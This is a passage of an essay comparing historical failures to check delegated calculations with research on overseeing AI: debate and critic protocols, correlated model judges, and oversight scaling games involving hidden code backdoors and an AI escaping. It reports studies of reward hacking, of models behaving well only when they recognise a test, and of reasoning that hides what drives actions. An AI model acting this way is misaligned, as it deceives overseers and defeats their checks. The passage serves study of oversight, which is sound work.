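High volume and expensive labour explain more of the choices, such as the parole tables and the ECG programs. But high volume did not make mechanization necessary. Comrie's German counterparts produced their almanac with eleven people with doctorates, while he had to manage with cheaper staff and machines. The four-colour theorem also fits this explanation poorly, since mathematicians needed only one proof, though it involved an enormous number of cases.

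People mainly delegated tasks that were expensive to do, and wrote the rules when they had to. Ease of checking was at most a secondary consideration, since hospitals, parole boards and the Post Office all went ahead without an adequate check. Some cases do fit a preference for tasks with easily checked results, including XCON's success, MYCIN's struggles and lenders' early use of scoring.

### The price of a check

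Checking may have lagged in some cases because it took as much work as the original task. This helps to explain the delay in checking the logarithm tables, which Sang spent decades recalculating, and the four-colour theorem, where Robertson and colleagues found it easier to write a new proof than to verify the old one. The Nautical Almanac counts against this explanation, because Maskelyne paid for a check of this kind from the start.

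The difference lay partly in how many people shared the cost of checking. The buyers of logarithm tables could together have paid for a recalculation many times over, but none of them had reason to pay for it alone. The government paid for one check of the almanac on behalf of every navigator. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) makes a similar point about science, where an author structures an argument once but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. It concludes that making one paper slightly easier to check benefits every later reader.

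The cost of checking matters more as production gets cheaper. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical analysis of discovery by AI, finds that when checking costs much more than generating, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how much people can check. For example, if each idea costs $1 to generate and $9 to check, a laboratory with $1,000 can generate and check 100 ideas. Halving the cost of generating them raises this to 105, while halving the cost of checking raises it to 182.

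Some empirical evidence supports this. The Taipei Times (2026) describes a randomized trial in which AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 19% slower, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The programmers worked on their own projects with early-2025 tools, so the figure is a poor guide to current tools, but the trial shows that checking can use up the time that generating code with AI saves.

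### Missing answers and shared mistakes

ECG reading best supports the idea that checking lagged because ground truth was missing. Lenders still have this problem, since they can't observe whether the people they refuse would have repaid. The Pentium is a clear counterexample, because anyone could check a division with pencil and paper, yet the flaw went unreported for over a year. MYCIN's developers also lacked ground truth, but they tested the system three times before anyone relied on it.

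Shared errors delay checking in a different way, by making people think they already have a check. Publishers compared their logarithm tables with other tables copied from Vlacq's, and the Post Office's auditors compared the cash with Horizon's own figure. Navigators had the same problem with tables outside the almanac. John Hamilton Moore put the tables they needed into a popular manual, and Ocean Navigator reports that he copied all his sources' mistakes and added several of his own.

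Engineers have tried to build independence into software by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such programs fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. N versions also cost about N times as much as one, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), which notes that people are experimenting with the idea again now that language models write programs cheaply. This solves the cost problem, but versions all written by one model may be less independent than those written by 27 people.

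The almanac shows that shared errors don't always cause checking to lag, because Hitchens caught two computers copying and Maskelyne also had the French almanac and the sky for comparison. Shared errors do the most damage when everyone relies on a single comparison.

### Who paid for the mistakes

Horizon best supports the view that checks come late when the people who choose a machine do not suffer from its errors. The Post Office chose Horizon, and subpostmasters paid for shortfalls that might not have existed. Lenders and Digital paid for their own systems' mistakes and checked them promptly. But Appel and Haken had their reputations at stake, and adequate verification still took 18 years. Maskelyne did not sail on the ships that used his almanac, but a public duty to get the figures right seems to have prompted checking as well as a financial loss would have.

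Bad incentives can undermine checking even when everyone behaves sensibly. In a model by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a worker may do a task by hand, pass on an AI's answer, or check the answer first and redo the task after finding an error. With the default values in one of their examples, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 points to the worker and failure costs 6. The employer gains 14 or loses 12, and bears 30% of the worker's effort. If the task takes 2.5 points of effort by hand, the average payoffs are:

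| Way of working | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| AI, unchecked | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, checked by someone who finds 17% of its errors | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| AI, checked by someone who finds 70% of its errors | 4.5 | 9.3 |

No one in the model has automation bias. The poor checker still does best by passing on the AI's answers unread, because finding even 17% of the errors takes hard work. This leaves the employer almost two points a task worse off than under the old way of working. With a good checker, both the employer and the checker gain.

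The model also has sharp thresholds, so a small improvement in someone's ability to check can switch them from doing everything by hand to delegating everything, and the employer may end up worse off. These results come from assumed payoffs, but they suggest why relying on inexperienced doctors to catch mistakes in ECG readings was risky, and why relying on Digital's former technical editors was much safer.

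Customers also differ in how much an error harms them. In a numerical example from *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025), most users lose 1.5 points from a wrong answer, while a high-stakes minority loses 10. A seller can offer a cheap model that is wrong 20% of the time or a more expensive one that is wrong 13% of the time. The better model is worth its price only when high-stakes users make up more than about a quarter of the market. Below that share, high-stakes users are left with a product that suits everyone else, much as Nicely used a chip that was accurate enough for most spreadsheets.

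Catalini and colleagues conclude that firms will check AI too little unless the law makes them liable for the harm, because a firm that deploys unverified AI keeps the gains while other people bear part of the risk. They also warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks.

However, more checking can have side effects that reduce its benefit. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some computing capacity to things the owners do not want, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy. If every firm spends more on verification, its agents do more useful work, firms want more employees to complement that work, and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which weakens the agents' incentive to do it and partly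 cancels the benefit of checking.

Pinter still finds that society can gain if firms together move a little spending from AI capacity to verification. The argument implies that the amount of checking alone is not enough to judge a policy.

### Bainbridge's impossible task

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) combines two more explanations, fading vigilance and fading skill, in its discussion of the people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable will automate everything possible. This leaves the operators with whatever the designer could not automate, and usually with watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

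Taking over from a machine is harder than ordinary operation because something has already gone wrong. But operators who only watch get out of practice and forget what they seldom use. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. At one plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

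After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

The most fundamental problem is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow the calculation fast enough to check it, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it may not be good enough to assess the result either.

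The Pentium case gives some support to the idea that a good record makes people less vigilant. Users had little reason to suspect a processor's arithmetic, and Nicely first blamed his compiler. The Horizon case is strong evidence against this as a general explanation, because the system went unchecked despite a bad record. Subpostmasters had complained for years, and Fujitsu had a long list of the system's faults.

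A case in which lost skill delayed the first check is harder to find. ECG reading comes closest, because some primary care doctors failed to correct the software's mistakes, but they may never have had the skill to do so. XCON's first supervisors had the necessary skill because they had done the job by hand, as Bainbridge would have predicted, but there is no record of whether their successors did worse. In mathematics, by contrast, more people learned to check computer proofs as more such proofs appeared. Skills also take years to fade, so their loss can better explain why an existing check deteriorates than why no check existed at the start.

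Evidence on whether people lose skills when machines take over a task is mixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of experienced doctors who began using AI to look for growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the share in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% before they began using it to 22.4% afterwards. But the study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients in the two periods differed. Older reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies concluded that using calculators improved pupils' skills. Pilots' manual skills survived automation fairly well, but their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next deteriorated.

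The loss may be more serious among people who never learn the work. Catalini and colleagues cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. If beginners become experts by doing routine work, automating that work could leave fewer people able to check the machines later. The employment figure cannot show whether this is happening, because lost jobs are only one possible cause of lost expertise.

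Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also wanted machines to fail obviously, as Babbage had when he designed his engine to jam when it failed. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, since they would get the least practice.

Her conclusion that monitoring is impossible assumes that the monitor has to judge the decision directly and while the process is running. Maskelyne's comparer could find errors in the Moon's position by subtraction, and had weeks to do it. Lean can check a proof that no mathematician could have found. People can therefore supervise a machine that outperforms them if they have a test that is easier than the task, but a doctor looking at an ECG often has no such test.

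### Inventing a check or paying for one

Checking clearly had to wait for better methods only for the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture. Proof assistants existed in 1976, but they could not handle proofs of that size. The Pentium is an intermediate case. Multiplying the quotient by the divisor would have exposed any wrong answer, but covering every possible division required a proof like the one AMD completed in 1996.

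In most of the other slow cases, people knew of a suitable check and did not pay for it or require it:

- Differences could have exposed many errors in logarithm tables, as they did in the almanac.
- Vold had tested parole scores on separate groups of men by 1931, before Illinois adopted its table.
- ECG specialists called for a shared set of test cases in 1975 and got results from one 16 years later.
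- The courts could have asked for Horizon's error log before convicting anyone.
- Lenders could accept a random sample of the applicants they now refuse.

Some of these checks, such as checking the tenth decimal place of a logarithm, may not have been worth the money. But cost cannot explain why the Post Office withheld existing records from defendants.

The distinction affects what would have helped. More research might have shortened the wait for formal proofs. For Horizon, a court order would have been more useful than a better method of testing software. The eventual check often depended on somebody outside the responsible institution, such as Sang with his private calculations, Nicely with his prime numbers, or the 555 subpostmasters with a company willing to fund their lawsuit. No outsider was needed where Maskelyne, Digital or a lender already had a reason to check.

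### Failures that people remember

Eight chosen cases cannot show how often checking lags. Scandals produce court judgments, inquiries and books, while a payroll program that worked properly for thirty years leaves little to write about. Suppose, for example, that societies delegated 1,000 tasks and checking came late for 100 of them. If historians wrote about half of the late cases and one in fifty of the others, they would describe 50 late cases and 18 prompt ones. Nearly three-quarters of the published cases would involve a lag, even though checking came late for only one in ten tasks.

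Errors in mathematical tables became famous this way. Swade argues that Lardner's 1834 article shaped later views of why Babbage built his engine. The Computer History Museum notes that Lardner was given to colourful predictions, such as that passengers on fast trains would suffocate.

The bias can also work in the opposite direction. If Nicely had studied a different problem, people might now regard the Pentium as another processor that ordinary testing had shown to be sound.

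This problem affects comparisons between similar tasks less than it affects a count of successes and failures. The almanac and the logarithm tables used much the same mathematics, and lenders use the same scores for the applicants they accept and those they refuse. In both pairs, checking was prompt where someone had a duty or a financial reason to find the errors, and slow or absent where the errors harmed people who could not easily discover them.

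## What the pattern suggests for overseeing AI

People who supervise AI often have nothing like Maskelyne's difference test. Someone who asks a model for a legal opinion or a large change to a program may be unable to tell a good answer from one that only looks good. *The Oversight Game* (2025) recounts that Dario Amodei and colleagues named this the problem of scalable oversight in 2016. Most of the methods researchers are now testing date from the few years after that.

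### Critics and debates

In the simplest method, one model answers a question and a second model, the critic, looks for a mistake. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, then examines the alleged mistake instead of the whole answer. Similarly, a person can settle a reported error in a table of logarithms by recalculating that one entry.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) traces the idea to 2022 work in which a model's critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics. Critics sometimes invented problems, so the judge still had to check their critiques.

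In their own experiment, a stronger model solved programming problems or abstract visual puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. The researchers could check these judgments by running the programs and comparing the puzzle grids with a key. In three of the five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher out of 100 with a critic than when it read only the solver's defence of its own work, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

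The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge then checked its criticism. In the two pairs that did not benefit, judges checked far less after receiving a critique and tended to summarise it instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result resembles what happened to medical residents who saw a computer's reading of an ECG first. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

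Geoffrey Irving and colleagues had proposed a fuller version in 2018 called debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. The hope is that a model defending a false answer must eventually make a claim that its opponent can show to be false.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technical subject they were unlikely to know well. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it did not improve when a single model argued for one of the statements.

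About half of the participants began with a mistaken view of the subject, so the debates did correct some misconceptions. But 57.6% is only modestly better than the 50% expected from chance. Groups that used a weighted vote reached 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could have been due to chance.

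Debate may be more useful for training models than for judging single answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models on competition-style mathematics. In the ordinary version, a weaker model voted eight times on each solution, and the model being trained was rewarded according to the share of votes it won. It soon learned to write wrong solutions that the weaker model accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

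In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned the votes the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer with the critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when a program with the answer key gave the rewards. The gain of two points is small, though it closes 45% of the gap between training without the critic and training with the answer key. The judge's longer reliability is more valuable, because a company without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

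The critic could also exploit the judge's tendency to favour longer objections. In early runs, its objections grew longer and longer, and it won almost every time. The researchers had to limit objections to at most 150 words, which may sometimes be too few to explain a valid one.

### Smaller parts and easier tasks

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that two other proposals from 2018, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, break a hard judgment into simpler ones that people can supervise and recombine. For example, an official assessing a long report on a new drug could have AI assistants recalculate each figure and compare each citation with its source, then check samples of their work. *The Oversight Game* describes a related success in mathematics, where feedback on every step of a model's reasoning worked significantly better than feedback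 on its final answers alone.

Splitting a check into smaller parts works well for a formal proof, which is correct if every step is correct. It works less well for a report on a drug's safety. Every figure in the report could be right, yet the report could leave out a trial that went badly. Ten studies might each seem to show that the drug is safe while relying on the same flawed measurement. Someone has to judge how strong the evidence from all ten is when taken together, and that judgment is hard to split up.

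A critic can make a long argument easier to check by pointing to the weakest part. If one step in a 100-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 10% chance of finding it, but a critic may be able to identify it immediately. This fails when an argument is so tangled that the critic can tell something is wrong but can't show where. Theorists call such arguments obfuscated and have designed newer forms of debate to reduce the risk.

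The fourth approach is to train a model on tasks that people can check and hope that its good behaviour carries over to tasks they can't check. Since 2023 researchers have studied a related method, weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's unreliable answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) distinguishes this method from those that try to improve the supervision itself.

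*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The strong models started with an average accuracy of 75.1%, below their weak teachers' 79.2%, because the teachers had already trained on the tasks. After learning from the teachers' answers, the strong models reached 82.5%. Learning from correct answers would have given them 86.3%. They gained more when their mistakes differed from their teachers'.

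The researchers could measure this because they had the correct answers. A company that trains a model on easy tasks and uses it on hard ones lacks the correct answers for the hard ones. It is in much the same position as a lender who estimates how refused applicants would have behaved by looking at the people who got loans.

### When the overseer is weaker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight suffers as the overseen model pulls ahead. They treated it as a game between a guard and an opponent, and rated both with Elo scores, as in chess. If the guard's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the guard's chance of winning is

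$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

A guard 400 points behind therefore wins one game in eleven. But a model can be better at guarding than at attacking, so the researchers estimated separately how skill in each role rises with general ability. They then calculated the guard's chances against an opponent whose general ability was 400 points higher:

| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
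|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help five villagers identify a secret enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault that the opponent hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks much the best, but a judge who guesses is right half the time, so 51.7% means that oversight has almost stopped working.

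These figures already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so five stages that each work 90% of the time give only a 59% chance of overall success.

The estimates are rough because they extrapolate from models from early 2025 or before, which played simplified games under instructions to deceive. The figure for code looks especially pessimistic, since even the strongest attackers won at most about half of the actual games against the weakest guards.

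The effect of general ability depends on the type of game. In debate, judges improved with general ability, while debaters' success at misleading them hardly changed. In the code game, attackers gained more than guards did. Someone who can choose how an AI system presents its work should therefore choose a form in which general ability helps overseers more than deceivers, much as Comrie chose formulas that made errors easy to find.

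### Judges that make the same mistakes

A model that judges another model may share its errors. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. After the researchers allowed for each model's accuracy, the correlation still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

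Among 130 models, the more accurate ones also made more similar mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in newer models. They estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5. The panels in the next table chose the better of two responses in 400 cases:

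| Panel | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Independent judges it is worth | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three different companies, yet they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. After Keach and Robbins copied from each other, Maskelyne could protect the almanac by choosing computers who lived far apart. Choosing models from different companies does not seem to offer similar protection. Using a different kind of program may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and cheaper, specialised judging models were wrong in many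 of the same places.

Independence does not guarantee accuracy either. The mixed panel had the most independent evidence, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok. Shared errors mainly make people too sure of a result. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system was significantly better than another in a test that counted every judge's vote as separate evidence, but not in a test that allowed for the overlap.

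A better second opinion may come from something other than a model, such as running the program or looking up the source. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of cases with trusted answers, which would show where a panel's members tend to go wrong together. ECG specialists asked for a similar set in 1975.

### What a review costs

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. That may be true of debate, but OpenAI routinely uses a critic model. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model reviews every change to the company's code and comments on possible mistakes.

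Each comment takes up an engineer's time. The team therefore wanted comments whose expected value was positive:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}.$$

Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. If half of the comments are right, each saves an average of 17.5 minutes. If only one in ten is right, each loses an average of 8.5 minutes, and engineers will sensibly start to ignore them. OpenAI therefore accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms.

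Engineers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate is encouraging, but it measures how engineers responded to the comments and is little evidence about the bugs the reviewer missed. OpenAI also reports that fewer changes needed repairs later, which is better evidence, but OpenAI gives no figures.

Trębacz (2025) admits in a talk to having several times thought a comment on code was wrong, only to find after an hour's work that it was right. Even experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to assess the comments found it hard when they had not written the code themselves. Comrie had also found that machines left people with much preparation and supervision to do.

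The same model writes and reviews much of this code, so it may overlook its own mistakes or learn to write code that passes its own review. OpenAI looked for signs of this and found that authors acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on AI-written changes and 53% of its comments on human-written ones. The company concluded that the reviewer was similarly effective on both. With a small budget for thinking, however, the reviewer found a smaller share of the known bugs in AI-written code.

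Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. In the talk, Trębacz said this had already begun to happen.

### Reviewers who get out of practice

A company could keep experienced engineers in case the automatic reviewer fails, but their skill may fade, as Bainbridge warned. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that decides how much to pay for staff to practise checking. In their example, a relatively weak checker and the staff together find 86.8% of errors, and if the checker breaks down, the staff alone find 75.0%. With a much better checker, the combined figure rises to 99.3%. But the organisation then has little reason to pay for practice, and when the checker first breaks down, the staff find only 21.5%.

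These numbers depend on assumptions about costs and learning, so they do not predict what would happen at a real company. They also aren't a reason to reject the better checker, which would find more errors overall as long as it was broken less than about a fifth of the time, even if staff never regained their skill during a breakdown. The danger is greater if the errors come during a breakdown, for example because an attacker or an untrustworthy AI waits for one.

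Retraining staff after a breakdown starts would come too late to help with the first decisions. If staff lose 10% of their skill in each period and training takes four periods to take effect, they need to start with about 37% more skill than the minimum. Accepting more false alarms is a quicker remedy. In the example, letting staff wrongly flag 20% of good work instead of 5% raises the share of errors they find from 21.5% to 50.6%.

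Some industries already require regular practice. An American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, but it does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

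Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, wear down their supervisors more immediately. An agent may ask for permission so often that its user stops reading the requests. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do exactly what its plan describes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating supervisors and deliberately slowing some decisions, but they bring together earlier research and do not test these remedies.

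### A person in the loop

Governments have often required human review without showing that it works. In 2022 the legal and technology scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the promise of human review can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works and then seek public approval.

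The AI Act, which the EU adopted two years later, requires more than a human reviewer. Its Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them for effective human oversight, and it specifically mentions automation bias. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe that the conditions for effective oversight are still poorly understood, and they propose judging oversight by whether it reduces harm. In a hospital, for instance, a radiologist might correct individual scans while someone else looks for errors that show up only across thousands of patients.

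Gaube and colleagues also warn against making people responsible without giving them the power to prevent harm. Subpostmasters were in this position because they had to answer for Horizon's figures but could not examine the system that produced them.

Small changes in what reviewers see can affect how well they review. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts more accurately with an AI assistant, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. In a much smaller study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a scientific paper scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to prove much, but a shared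 critique could easily make reviewers less independent.

Reviewers can also do too much. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which most people asked to oversee a test-grading AI began grading all the tests themselves. This is thorough, but it has the same drawback as Pascal's advice. They later thought of focusing on cases where a mistake would matter most, such as a student who had narrowly failed.

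### Tasks that come with a check

People relied on results from logarithm tables and Horizon before they had an adequate way to check them. AI has partly reversed this order. Elasky and colleagues note that models rival the best humans in fields where a program can verify the answer, but lag in areas such as creative writing and experimental design. Margondai and colleagues likewise find that AI has overtaken experts fastest on bounded, clearly specified tasks that are easy to evaluate.

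The likely reason is that training needs a check. A model can attempt a programming problem thousands of times and get a reward whenever its code passes an automatic test. Nobody can assess thousands of legal opinions as easily. The check therefore has to exist before the model becomes good at the task, as Lean did before Claude used it to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

This is reassuring about mathematics, but people also use the same models for work that has no automatic check. They will ask a model that writes good code for business plans and medical advice, and its success with code is weak evidence that those are sound. For such tasks, people may well continue to rely on machines first and check them later, as they did in the past.

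A check also becomes less informative once a model has trained on it, as when Burgess's scores were checked on the same parolees he had used to build them. The model may have learned to pass the tests without learning to do the work, so its users need a different check.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a table of logarithms, a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 1,000 tasks. In 3,000 tests, researchers would have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in them, only the other 300 can reveal the harm, and the chance falls to 26%. If it recognises every test, the chance is zero, however many tests they run.

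The closest historical parallel is therefore the people who did the calculations. Keach and Robbins knew that someone would compare their work, and they passed the comparison by copying. They had to meet or write to each other to do this, but two copies of a model may produce the same misleading answer without communicating.

One way to look for deception is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that this reasoning may not reflect what drove a model's actions. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) adds that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

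Each of the historical machines also did only one kind of work. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, points out that a calculator cannot formulate a problem or explain a result, so pupils still had to learn those skills. A calculator is also reliable within its limits and gives no answer outside them. Generative AI attempts almost everything, and its wrong answers can sound as confident as its right ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes leading systems that match experts on graduate-level science questions but still fail at some basic tasks. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that a system will do well on another.

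AI models also change much faster than the earlier machines did. The Illinois parole table and the early ECG programs were in use for more than a decade before anyone tested them adequately. A leading AI model may have a successor within months, so an evaluation that takes a year could describe a system few people still use. XCON is a better precedent for overseeing AI because its supervisors kept checking it as it changed.

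The most hopeful difference is that AI can do much of the checking. A modern model could do tedious checks, such as recalculating Sang's logarithms or working through Appel and Haken's proof, which weakens the excuse that checking takes too much work. Relying on AI this way is safest when a simpler system makes the final check, as Lean's kernel does for proofs. When the only check on one model is another model's opinion, their agreement may be little better evidence than agreement between two tables copied from Vlacq's, which would repeat the same errors.

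No test of a model's intentions is yet as dependable as Lean's test of a proof. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Horizon got no outside review of this kind in its first decade. Anthropic had claimed that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It did not think Anthropic's report was adequate to confidently rule out that the models had aims their makers did not intend.
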